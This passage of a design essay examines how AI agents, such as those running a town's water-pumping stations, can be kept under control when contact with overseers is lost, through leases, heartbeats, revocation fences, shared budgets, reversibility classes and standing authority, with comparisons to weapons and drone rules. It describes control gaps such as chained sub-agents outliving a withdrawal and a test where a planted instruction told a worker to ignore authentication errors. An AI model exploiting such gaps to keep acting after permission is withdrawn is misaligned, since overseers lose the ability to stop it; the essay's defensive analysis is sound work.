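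Deochake also tested the scheme on agents driven by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. After the parent stopped, five workers with hour-long tokens made 175 more calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. When heartbeats were required, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In another test, a planted instruction told a worker to ignore authentication errors. The worker kept trying, but the services refused all ten attempts. In a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, killing the root agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, which was under the 20-second limit.

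Healthy agents also lose access when heartbeats go missing. Deochake simulated a network that lost 10% of heartbeats and found that services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests, but the simulation treated the losses as independent. In a second simulation, agents passed heartbeats to each other. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of agents had no route to the source, and services wrongly refused 10.8% of requests however reliable the individual links were. When each agent forwarded them to five others, services wrongly refused none.

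A longer break in contact would freeze every sub-agent after 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work. The suggested remedies include heartbeats signed in advance and a grace period. Deochake presents them as leaving safety intact, but they give sub-agents more time to act after their parent is stopped. Three extra periods of grace, for example, would increase that time from 40 seconds to 70.

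### Which sub-agents lose their permission

Leases can add up when agents pass work down a chain. Suppose the station's agent gives a sub-agent a new 60-second lease just as its own 60 seconds are ending, and the sub-agent does the same for a helper. The helper can then act for almost three minutes after the centre's withdrawal. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), a draft internet standard, prevents this by requiring that no delegated credential outlive its parent. The whole chain then expires within the first 60 seconds, apart from clock errors and actions already under way.

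It is harder to decide who should lose permission when sub-agents have more than one parent. Suppose stations 1 and 2 both authorise a shared purchasing agent, which authorises a delivery agent run by the supplier. If the centre withdraws station 1's authorisation, the purchasing agent should keep working for station 2. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose permission as those with no remaining route to a trusted source. If G is the network of authorisations, e the one withdrawn, and reach(G) the set of agents that a trusted source can reach through G, these agents are

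reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where the backslash means "without". A simpler system that cuts off everyone below the withdrawn authorisation would stop station 2 from buying chlorine. The opposite mistake is also possible. If station 1 had been the only parent, the supplier's delivery agent should lose permission too, but a withdrawal recorded only in the town's own system would miss it. Reid and colleagues make the general point that an organisation can no longer control every agent by itself once its agents work with those of other organisations.

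Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of agent workflows built with LangGraph, a popular framework. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another parent, their rule always kept the agent working, while the simpler rule always cut it off. Withdrawals restricted to one organisation's records missed at least one agent in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary. The runs repeated only 25 distinct set-ups, which the researchers designed themselves, so the totals are weak evidence of how often such cases arise in practice.

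Their work also shows that calculating the effects of several withdrawals separately can miss agents that should be removed. If the centre withdraws both stations' authorisations and calculates the effect of each separately, neither calculation removes the purchasing agent, because each treats the other station's approval as still valid. This method missed at least one agent in about 21% of roughly 40,000 simulated combinations. The rule requires only one parent's approval, so it would need changing for orders that two stations must approve together.

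VERA determines who should lose permission and leaves other software to deliver that decision. A sub-agent that was offline at the time may come back days later with a stored copy of its old permission. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) deal with this by checking every protected action against a central record, so the withdrawal takes effect the next time the sub-agent attempts one. If the checking service can't get up-to-date evidence, it refuses or holds the action.

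### Jobs already in a queue

Some work can continue without a running agent. Suppose station 3 has put a chlorine order in a supplier's queue. The centre then cancels the task, revokes the agent's password and sees the agent's program exit, but the supplier's computer can still process the order that evening. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* uses a similar case to show that a successful cancellation, a revoked credential and a stopped program, even together, do not prove that the work has ended.

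Its protocol needs two steps. A "cut" retires the permission in a central record, so that nobody can issue anything new under it. A "fence" at each service that carries out actions then refuses anything that relies on the retired permission. The tests applied these steps to a job that was already scheduled:

| What the overseer did | What happened to the scheduled job |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | It took effect in both tests |
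| Made a cut without a fence | It took effect in the one test |
| Made a cut and a fence | The service refused it in both tests |

The fence also held after a restart and against a program that had been running since before the cut. All 17 test cases, including these two, gave the expected result. None involved a real outside service, so they show that the logic works but not that a chemical supplier would agree to install a fence.

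The purchasing agent shared by stations 1 and 2 may keep its permission through station 2 while still holding a job from station 1. Under the protocol, it can finish that job only if the remaining permission independently covers exactly the same work. Otherwise, station 2's approval would let through an order that the centre had tried to stop.

The centre may be unable to set up a fence during an outage, but the protocol also accepts an expiry time that the service itself enforces, which makes the lease useful again. If an order carries an expiry time and the supplier checks it before shipping, the order lapses without anyone having to contact the supplier.

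That time has to suit the supplier's queue rather than the agent's lease. If the supplier processes orders every four hours, a 60-second limit would cancel almost all of them. An order valid for four hours would usually go through, but it could take effect almost four hours after the centre withdrew permission, long after the agent had stopped at 80 seconds.

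## Which actions may continue without contact

Once its lease has expired, the agent at station 3 may not take any action that requires one. A designer can decide which actions may continue by considering whether each could break a shared rule when combined with other stations' actions that the agent can't see, and how much of its effect could be corrected if the centre later rejects it. Stopping everything would be simpler, but it would treat changing a pump's speed the same as sending a notice to every household.

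### Actions that stay valid when combined

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, asked when several copies of a database can accept changes without consulting each other. Their answer is a property called invariant confluence. An invariant is a rule that the records must always obey, such as "total spending this month is at most $12,000". A set of actions is invariant confluent if any two results that separate parties can reach, each valid alone, remain valid when merged. If I(D) means that the records D obey the rule, and ⊔ means merging, the condition is

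I(D₁) and I(D₂) together imply I(D₁ ⊔ D₂)

for every D₁ and D₂ that the actions can produce from the same starting point.

Setting a chlorine dose passes the test. No station may dose above a fixed maximum, and each station changes only its own setting, so if stations 1 and 2 are both within the maximum, the merged record contains two acceptable settings.

Spending from the shared budget fails. The stations have already spent $7,000 when stations 1 and 2 each order $3,000 of chemicals. Each records a total of $10,000, which is allowed, but the merged total is $13,000.

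Bailis and colleagues prove that the test is exact. If the actions pass, each party can check the rule against its own copy, act, and merge later. If they fail, no software can let every party act without consulting the others, merge their records later and guarantee that the rule holds throughout. The proof resembles the one for CAP in that a station cannot tell whether the others have been idle or have used up the remaining room.

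Whether an action passes depends on the rule as well as the action. Under the spending limit, cancelling an order passes because it lowers the total, while placing an order fails. Shutting a station down for maintenance passes if the only rule concerns that station's own tank. It fails if at least three of the four stations must be pumping, because two stations could both shut down, each acting on information that the other three were still running.

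A small design change can make an action safe to continue without contact. If every agent takes the next order number from a common series, two of them may both issue order 418. If each station uses its own series (3-001, 3-002 and so on for station 3), their numbers cannot clash.

An action that would otherwise pass can fail if the centre is able to withdraw permission. For example, if every order must name a supplier on an approved list, placing orders passes when the centre can only add suppliers, but fails when it can also remove them, because a system that has lost contact may order from a supplier that is no longer approved.

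Many ordinary business rules are invariant confluent. Bailis and colleagues found this to be true of ten of the twelve rules in TPC-C, a standard database test that imitates a wholesaler's order processing. Their prototype, which coordinated only where necessary, processed new orders at 25 times the rate in the earlier results they compared it with.

The test protects only written rules. If stations 1 and 2 feed the same main, its pressure depends on both pumps. A rule that limits each pump separately would pass the test, but the main could still burst. An action can also pass and still be a bad idea. For example, a false boil-water notice breaks no shared limit.

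### Conclusions that later news cannot overturn

Hellerstein and Alvaro's CALM (consistency as logical monotonicity) theorem applies a similar test to conclusions. As *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) states it, a problem has a consistent solution without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Roughly, a conclusion is monotonic if new information can add to it but never overturn it.

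The statement "Station 3's sensors have detected contamination" is monotonic, because no report from another station can make it false. "No station has detected contamination" is not monotonic, because the next message may show that it is false. A disconnected agent can therefore raise an alarm on its own evidence, but it cannot declare the whole town's water safe.

*Keeping CALM* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not show programmers how to build a system that needs no coordination. Database researchers already had a method for handling a shared budget.

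### Dividing a shared limit in advance

In 1986 Patrick O'Neil proposed the escrow method, which lets concurrent transactions draw on one quantity by reserving in advance what each may use. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) developed it into the bounded counter, which needs no central authority. The difference between the counter's value and its limit is divided into rights, which are shared among copies of the counter. In the paper's example, a counter that stands at 40 must not fall below 10. That leaves 30 rights to subtract one, and three copies can hold ten each. As long as each copy uses only its own rights, the counter stays within its limit even when the copies cannot see what the others are doing.

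The town has $5,000 of its $12,000 left when all four stations lose contact with the centre and with each other. If each agent trusts the last known balance, each believes it may spend $5,000, so together they can spend $20,000, which is $15,000 too much. With local budgets of $1,250 each, they cannot overspend.

The town could also choose something in between. If each station may spend s dollars, the worst possible overspend is 4s − 5,000.

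| Each station may spend | The four together may spend | Worst overspend |
|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | $5,000 | None |
| $2,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 |
| $3,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| $5,000 (the last known balance) | $20,000 | $15,000 |

A town that could absorb an overrun of $3,000 might reasonably accept that risk to give each station $2,000.

The centre has to set the shares aside before any agent loses contact. If an agent works out its quarter only after losing contact, the others may not know that it has claimed the money. For example, if only station 3 loses contact when $8,000 is left, it might claim $2,000. The other three would still see $8,000 available and could spend all of it.

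Each station tracks its remaining share with a simple sum:

remaining = original share + received from others − sent to others − spent

Only station 3 can send or spend its own money, so it always has up-to-date figures for the two amounts it must subtract. News of money sent to it may arrive late, but the delay can only make it too cautious. Suppose it started with $1,250, received $500 from station 1 and has spent $900. It has $850 left, but it will calculate only $350 until the message about the $500 arrives.

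Balegas and colleagues tested this on three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. They set a counter to 6,000 and had many programs count it down. With ordinary counters, each program read the value, checked it and then subtracted, and the total went further past the limit as the number of programs grew. Bounded counters never passed the limit and added about two milliseconds to each operation under light load. A fully consistent counter made distant users wait for a message to cross a continent or an ocean.

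The drawback is that money can be stuck at stations that don't need it. If station 3 needs $2,000 of chlorine during the outage, it can buy only $1,250 worth, while $3,750 sits unused at the other stations. In normal operation, the bounded counter reduces this problem by moving rights between copies in the background. A copy that runs low requests half the difference between its rights and those of a copy with more. Rights cannot cross a partition, but copies on the same side can still transfer them. If stations 3 and 4 can still reach each other, they have $2,500 between them, which is enough for the order.

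The town would need $8,000 of unspent budget to guarantee that any one station could place a $2,000 order alone, because nobody knows in advance which station will need to. It has that much at the start of the month, when each station's share is $3,000, but not once it has spent more than $4,000. An outage late in the month therefore restricts the stations more than the same outage early on.

Unequal shares can help where demand is predictable. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) suggests dividing the budget by expected demand, keeping small emergency reserves in several places, and rebalancing before a planned disconnection. A central reserve would not help, since disconnected stations could not reach it.

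### When an order gets no answer

A local budget fails if an agent loses track of its own spending. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a coordinator is allowed two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply is lost, so the coordinator assumes the payment failed and refunds it. B uses the refund to make another payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments on a budget of two, although every step looked correct to the party that took it.

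Station 3 could make the same mistake alone. It places an $800 order, gets no reply, adds the $800 back to its budget and spends the full $1,250 elsewhere. If the supplier did receive the first order, the station has spent $2,050.

Zhu and Wang's design never treats silence as a refund. The agent reserves the highest possible charge before it sends a request. The money stays charged until the receiving system returns signed proof, either that the request succeeded and what it cost, or that it never took effect and never can. If no proof arrives, staff can write the amount off, but the agent can't spend it again. At every moment,

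available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = budget issued

"In transit" covers money moving from one agent to another. After the unanswered order, $450 of station 3's $1,250 is available and $800 is uncertain.

Under stated assumptions, the paper proves that retries and restarts cannot create money, that the system charges each operation at most once, and that each side of a partition can spend only what it held when the partition began. It also proves that two isolated agents cannot both be free to spend the same unassigned dollar, because each would approve its own request and together they would spend it twice. Assigning the dollar to one agent in advance prevents this, but the other agent can then no longer spend it.

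The assumptions require the supplier's system to recognise a repeated order, refuse new orders made under an outdated permission, and answer queries about what it has accepted. It must never charge more than the reserved maximum, and the agent must have no other way to pay. A supplier that takes orders by email would probably fail to meet most of these conditions, and the $800 might then stay frozen long after the outage.

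Zhu and Wang checked all 16,592 distinct reachable states of a small model with two units of budget and two actors, and none broke the rules. They also ran ten scenarios on a working prototype with two database processes, killed a process nine times at awkward moments, and found no overspending. When they deliberately restored the refund after a timeout, both the model and the prototype's separate checker detected the error. The tests did not involve a language model. The prototype also did not include transfers between separate databases, so the evidence for such transfers comes from proofs and small models. Zhu and Wang cite an earlier catalogue of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

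The same bookkeeping can limit things other than money. In this design, a budget can list several quantities, such as dollars, paid calls and disclosures, and an agent cannot exchange one for another without separate authorisation. For example, the town could allow each station two notices per outage, and a station could not use unspent dollars to send a third.

### What anyone can undo

A budget limits how much an agent does, but it doesn't distinguish a mistake that the centre can correct from one that it can't. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

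| Class | Definition | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | It changes nothing in the outside world | Reading the tank level |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Changing an alarm setting |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action leaves an acceptable result | Ordering chlorine, then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of a log |

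In computing, "idempotent" usually describes any action that has no further effect when repeated, such as setting a pump to a given speed. Zhai and colleagues use it only for actions that leave the world as it was.

They argue that the difficulty of undoing an action depends on the action itself, so a more capable model faces the same difficulty once the action has happened. It helps to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, or to put the irreversible step last. During an outage, an agent could compare prices and draft an order, leaving only the final submission for when contact returns.

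Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

1. Someone has recorded the previous state in full.
2. The agent can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Disclosure can never meet the third condition, because deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, and operators may not move it to a less severe one. Any action their software does not recognise also goes in the most severe class.

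Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi would treat an email to an outsider as disclosure. Which classification is better depends on what was wrong with the message. A correction may repair a false statement, but it cannot make a leaked password secret again. A disconnected agent that can't tell which class applies should assume the stricter one, disclosure.

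Whether the centre can undo an action also depends on when it learns of the action, which may be hours later. If a supplier accepts cancellations for two hours, the centre can still cancel an order after a 20-minute outage, but not one placed at the start of a four-hour outage. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem in experiments with files, where restoring a saved copy also erased changes that somebody else had made since. Designers should therefore classify an action by whether the centre could still undo it at the end of a long outage, rather than immediately after the agent acts.

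The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register covers 536 tools that agents can call. It classes 333 as changing nothing and puts 115 of the other 203 in the most severe class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the register and 67 were more severe. A town that copied such a list should expect to move some tools into a stricter class.

Even reading a web page can disclose data, because the request can carry data out in its address. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any call that could send data out as disclosure, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recordings of agents under attack and could identify the harmful action in 29 cases. Their rule would have required approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The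 11 extra cases all depended on treating web visits as possible leaks.

This kind of caution would disrupt harmless work during an outage. In 1,209 harmless runs, the same rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the runs that had originally succeeded would have needed no approval. With nobody available to approve, the AI system would have had to stop partway through the others, or at least find another route.

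Waiting can also be irreversible. If an agent withholds a warning and people drink contaminated water, a later message can't undo the harm. Reversibility affects how much harm a wrong action does, so it belongs in the comparison of expected harm but can't replace that comparison.

### Delegation envelopes

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, uses the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if it is what the agent was asked to do, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted procedure, and is within the agent's authority.

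An agent often cannot be certain that all four conditions hold. Armesto and Kolb therefore let the required confidence depend on the severity of the action, R:

probability that all four conditions hold ≥ α(R)

The threshold α stays the same or rises as severity increases. A town might require 90% confidence to change a pump's speed and 99.9% to issue a public notice.

The main example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It may rebook a domestic trip on its own if the cabin stays the same, the fare rises by no more than $200, and its information on available flights is less than 15 minutes old. It asks first in borderline cases, and must escalate or do nothing when a case is clearly outside these limits. An agent without contact has nobody to ask, so it should hold off on borderline cases too.

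The envelope also shrinks as the outage continues, because the agent's evidence gets older. If the town requires a price list that the centre has confirmed within the past hour, the agent must stop ordering an hour after the last confirmation. It can keep controlling the pumps for as long as the station's own gauges work.

Checking each action separately is not enough. Armesto and Kolb note that an institution may allow a person to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both in the same transaction. Small steps can also add up. If an agent may raise the chlorine dose by 5% without asking, ten such steps raise it by 63%. The envelope therefore needs a limit on the total change since contact was lost.

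An action inside the envelope is authorised but may still be unwise. If the town's policy is bad, the agent will follow it anyway, and during an outage nobody is there to notice.

### Acting on old information

An action that was right when an agent prepared it can be wrong by the time it takes effect. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a message waiting in a queue while the recipient's contact details change or somebody withdraws approval. At a pumping station, an agent might queue a notice about a burst main at two o'clock that goes out at five, after a crew has finished the repair. The agent should check the facts again immediately before sending.

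An isolated agent can recheck only what it can observe for itself. For everything else, the designer should ask which way outdated information would mislead it. Station 3 can safely use an old record of its own share, because any update it has missed could only have increased that share. An old balance for the whole town is dangerous because the other stations may have spent more since then, and an old list of approved suppliers is dangerous because the centre may have removed one. Zhu and Wang's design applies this principle by requiring an agent that has used up its share to obtain more or refuse the request, and never to fall back on the last known total.

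### Six actions at the stations

The table applies these tests to a station that has lost contact with the centre and the other three stations. It assumes a local budget of $1,250 and shows what a designer could allow after the agent's ordinary lease has expired.

An agent that has lost contact may issue a boil-water notice but should wait to announce that the notice has ended, even though both are disclosures. The station's own sensors provide enough information for the notice, and withholding it could make people ill. The announcement depends on results from all four stations, and delaying it means only that people boil water for longer than necessary. The regulators advise against letting language models make safety decisions, so conventional alarms should determine whether there is contamination, and the agent should send only wording that the town has already approved.

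The expected-cost rule limits the routine order to about two hours, because after that the risk that the centre has withdrawn its permission becomes too high.

| Action | Shared limit | Reversibility | Urgency | Cost of delay | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change its own pump speed | None, if the station has its own main | Reversible, though the water already pumped is not | High when the tank is low | Homes lose water | Continue, within the controllers' limits |
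| Place a routine $600 chlorine order | The $12,000 budget | Compensable until the supplier ships it | Moderate | A $100 surcharge | Order from its local budget during the first two hours |
| Place a $2,000 chlorine order | The $12,000 budget, and more than its share | Compensable until the supplier ships it | Moderate | A surcharge, then a shortage if the outage is long | Prepare the order and hold it |
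| Shut down for maintenance | At least three stations must be pumping | Reversible only with a technician | Low | Usually small | Wait |
| Send a boil-water notice | None | Irreversible | Very high | People may fall ill | Send the approved wording if the station's own alarms detect contamination |
| Announce that the water is safe again | All four stations must be clear | Irreversible | Low | People boil water for longer than they need to | Wait |

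## Authority granted before contact is lost

Standing authority is permission, given before contact is lost, for an agent to take stated actions during the loss. Unlike a lease, which ends an agent's permission when contact is lost, it lets some actions continue. For example, a disconnected station might send a boil-water notice in wording that the town approved months earlier. Nobody at the centre decides that day to send it, but the town could still argue that a person was in control, because a person had decided what the station should do.

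The argument that such actions remain under human control has three premises:

1. **Foresight.** The person had this kind of situation in mind.
2. **Specificity.** The instruction settled what to do and left the system little to choose.
3. **No relevant change.** The facts behind the decision still hold when the system acts.

If all three are true, the system carries out a human decision much as an executor carries out a will. But the person can't step in, and people disagree about whether that matters. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, defines "control" to include both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. American policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a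 weapon, and does not require manual control. A person can exercise judgement in advance, so standing authority can meet the American standard, but it can't meet Human Rights Watch's definition once the link is down, because nobody can perform the physical act.

### The Pentagon's rule for lost communications

The American military once had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons that lost contact. These weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2012) required designers to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", those on unmanned platforms would not select and attack new targets by themselves.

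The version now in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that sentence. The closest replacement says that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If they can't, they must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A weapon without a link can't obtain input, so it has to break off. However, this requirement applies only when a weapon leaves the limits, so one that loses its link while still inside them may carry on.

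The deletion probably matters less than it first appears. A weapon with any mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets now needs the senior review required for autonomous weapons, and that includes a mode that switches on when the link fails. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, did not mention the deletion when he annotated the changes he thought most significant in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Still, the old rule required engineers to design for one particular failure. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is substantively unchanged in the 2023 text, depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do, so it is less help if a fault causes the weapon to pick a new target.

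American policy treats fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, differently but does not ban them. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this in cases of urgent military need. These officials approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it, so they can foresee only general kinds of situation, and the commander who launches it must judge the specific circumstances. The limits on time and area make that easier, and Scharre reads them as ruling out autonomous weapons that can operate indefinitely or over an unlimited area.

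Some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. The 2012 directive allowed this only where people were present, and Scharre points out that those people could shut the weapon down by hand. Since 2023, the exemption has also covered weapons that are in a different place from the operator and connected by a network. If that link breaks, the operator could lose the only way to stop the weapon. But the directive also requires that operators be able to intervene even when the weapon system fails, and it lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. Taken literally, this requirement would mean that a remote weapon needs a second link or a way to stop itself.

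The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons may be about to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update on 5 June 2026, to be completed within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported that the update was still pending on 24 July, and there seems to have been no public report of a new version since. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that does not guarantee a public announcement.

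### Tanks that scatter after approval

Just Security describes a case in which two of the premises may not hold. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover. May the drones hunt for the individual tanks?

The commander foresaw an attack on tanks, and the order was specific. The 2023 directive even gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a target group that an operator can select. But the formation no longer exists. If tanks move at speed v for a time t, each could be anywhere in an area of

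π(vt)²

A tank formation moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 20 square kilometres after five minutes, 314 after 20 minutes and 1,257 after 40. Roads and terrain would reduce these figures, but doubling the delay would still roughly quadruple the area to search. The commander's order was specific when given, but by then the drones would have to decide which tanks had belonged to the formation, and which vehicles were tanks at all.

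The commander could have written a broader order, such as "attack any tank in this area", which would still have applied after the scattering. But under the directive, a general class of targets is not a specific target group, so a weapon following that order would be choosing its own targets. Standing authority in general has this problem, because a narrow instruction soon stops fitting the facts and a broad one leaves the choice to the machine. If the town tells station 3 to buy a stated product from a stated supplier, the order fails when the supplier runs out. An order to get chlorine somehow would still apply, but it would leave nearly every decision to the agent.

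Weapons already in use differ in how much a person settles beforehand. The details in the table come from Just Security.

| Weapon | What a person had decided | What it could do without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Early Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition | The individual target | Keep pursuing that target |
| Ukrainian quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | The final target groups | Adjust their route, identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact |
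| Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya | Disputed | Reportedly attack convoys and retreating forces, though its maker rejects the claim that it acted autonomously |
| V2U, a Russian loitering munition | Reportedly no individual target | Reportedly find, select and attack targets |

The argument that a human was in control is strongest for the Switchblade, whose operator gave up control only for the final dive, when there was little time for anything to change. It is weakest for the V2U, if the reports are right. CSIS is more cautious about the V2U and writes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, although Russia has come closest.

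### Does jamming make autonomy necessary?

Most military drones depend on a continuous link to a pilot. CSIS writes that most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link. In Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, an army that needs a person's approval for every attack can lose much of its force to a jammer, while an opponent whose drones choose their own targets keeps fighting. Each side therefore has a reason to hand over more decisions to its drones. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said they may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if their competitors do.

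Jamming means that drones need to keep working without a link, but choosing targets is only one part of that work. A drone can navigate by camera, follow a target its operator has already selected, or fly home without deciding whom to attack. An airfield or a bridge stays in place, so the operator can pick it as the target before launch and jamming changes little. The case for letting the drone choose is stronger for moving targets, where an army may have to either abandon the attack or let the weapon select the target.

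Human Rights Watch would have the weapon abandon the attack. Its critique of the 2023 directive doesn't discuss jamming as a reason for autonomy, but it objects to a new passage stating that minimising failures "does not mean" never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch argues that never engaging may be appropriate for a weapon that operates without meaningful human control or that targets people. An army under fire would find that hard to accept. But the military benefit of continuing is not evidence that a human is still in control, and an enemy who can jam the link can also choose when human supervision ends.

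Armies would want more autonomous drones even if jamming never cut their radio links, because a typical strike by a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS.

### Drones that lose their control link

Civil aviation has an easier task, because an unarmed drone that loses its link usually needs only to land without hitting anything. Pilots plan for this before take-off. A small drone commonly hovers for a few seconds in case the signal returns, climbs to a preset height, flies back to its launch point and lands. A larger one may circle at an agreed place first. In the United States, a large drone under air traffic control can also transmit the code 7400 to signal a lost link. Its standing instructions are more useful when controllers know them, because they can then keep other aircraft away from its planned route.

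Part 107, the American rule for small drones, requires the pilot to ensure that the aircraft will pose no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason, but does not prescribe a particular manoeuvre. The pilot must also keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal placed responsibility on the company operating the drones rather than on an individual pilot, and relied on automated flight under human supervision. Losing the link changes less for an automated aircraft, because it is already following a plan.

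"Return to the launch point" easily meets the first two premises, because a pilot can foresee a lost signal and the route is exact. The premise that nothing has changed can still fail. A drone launched from a moving boat may fly back to where the boat was and land in the sea. A crane put up after the pilot set the return height may block the route.

In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland. It should have returned to base by itself, but a software fault prevented this, and it strayed into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. The instruction to return was sound, but the helicopter did not carry it out. The argument for human control therefore needs a fourth premise, that the system will follow its instructions.

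In September 2009 an American Reaper drone stopped responding over Afghanistan and headed for the border, so the US Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down. This crude stop control worked because it didn't depend on the broken link. The equivalent for the pumping stations is a technician with a key to the switch room.

### Bombers that turn back and submarines that may fire

In the late 1950s the US Air Force had a procedure for sending nuclear bombers towards the Soviet Union before anyone had decided to attack. Each bomber flew to a set point and could go further only if its crew received and authenticated a coded order. If no order came, it turned back. The Air Force called the procedure "fail safe", and later "positive control".

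The crew turned round if the order did not come, whether headquarters had decided against war, the radio had broken, or an attack had destroyed headquarters. This could prevent the United States from retaliating, but it also meant that a broken radio could not start a war.

British missile submarines can't always treat silence as an order to stop, because an enemy could then prevent British retaliation by killing the country's leaders first. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of each of the four submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the British government. The contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. According to public accounts, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under an ally's command, and leaving the decision to the commander.

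Because the wrong inference could be catastrophic, silence on one channel is not enough. The commander has to make a series of checks, and the historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Some invented figures show why separate checks matter. Suppose that on any given day the chance that an attack has destroyed the government is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that an ordinary fault silences a channel is 1 in 1,000. After silence on one channel, the probability of an attack is only

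0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

If two channels fail independently, ordinary faults silence both only once in a million days, so when both are silent the probability of an attack rises from about 1% to about 91%. But if both channels use the same aerial and it has broken, the second channel's silence is no further evidence of an attack, and the probability stays at about 1%.

The letters depend entirely on the argument about prior authority, whereas the bomber procedure doesn't need it because silence never authorises an attack. A prime minister writing a letter certainly foresees the situation, since the letter is only for that situation. The instructions vary in how specific they are. "Retaliate" settles the main question, while "use your own judgement" leaves it to a human commander. The premise that nothing has changed is the weakest. The prime minister may have written the letter years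 earlier, without knowing who would attack or whether the war would already be over. The main reason for threatening retaliation is to deter an attack, and deterrence has already failed by the time anyone opens the letter.

A machine that followed such an order would remove the last person able to notice any of this. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

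### Writing a standing instruction

A standing instruction needs a scope, a duration, conditions that cancel it and a person who answers for the result. For a routine chlorine order at station 3, it could look like this:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Scope | One order of up to $600 for the usual product from the named supplier, paid from the station's local budget |
| Duration | Two hours from the last message that the centre answered. After that, the agent may prepare orders but must hold them |
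| Cancelled by | Renewed contact, a change in the product or price, or a water-quality alarm |
| Who answers | The duty manager who signed it, for orders within its terms. The head of engineering, if the software departs from them |

The scope should be a list of permitted actions, of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and the duration should run from the last confirmed contact. The instruction itself should also expire. Britain's letters lapse when the prime minister leaves office, and the town could similarly require each new manager to sign the order again, which would give someone a reason to reread it.

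The station has to be able to detect the cancelling conditions on its own. A condition such as "stop if the supplier's chlorine is contaminated" will never take effect during an outage if only the centre receives the warning. The town has to limit that risk by authorising a shorter duration or a smaller order.

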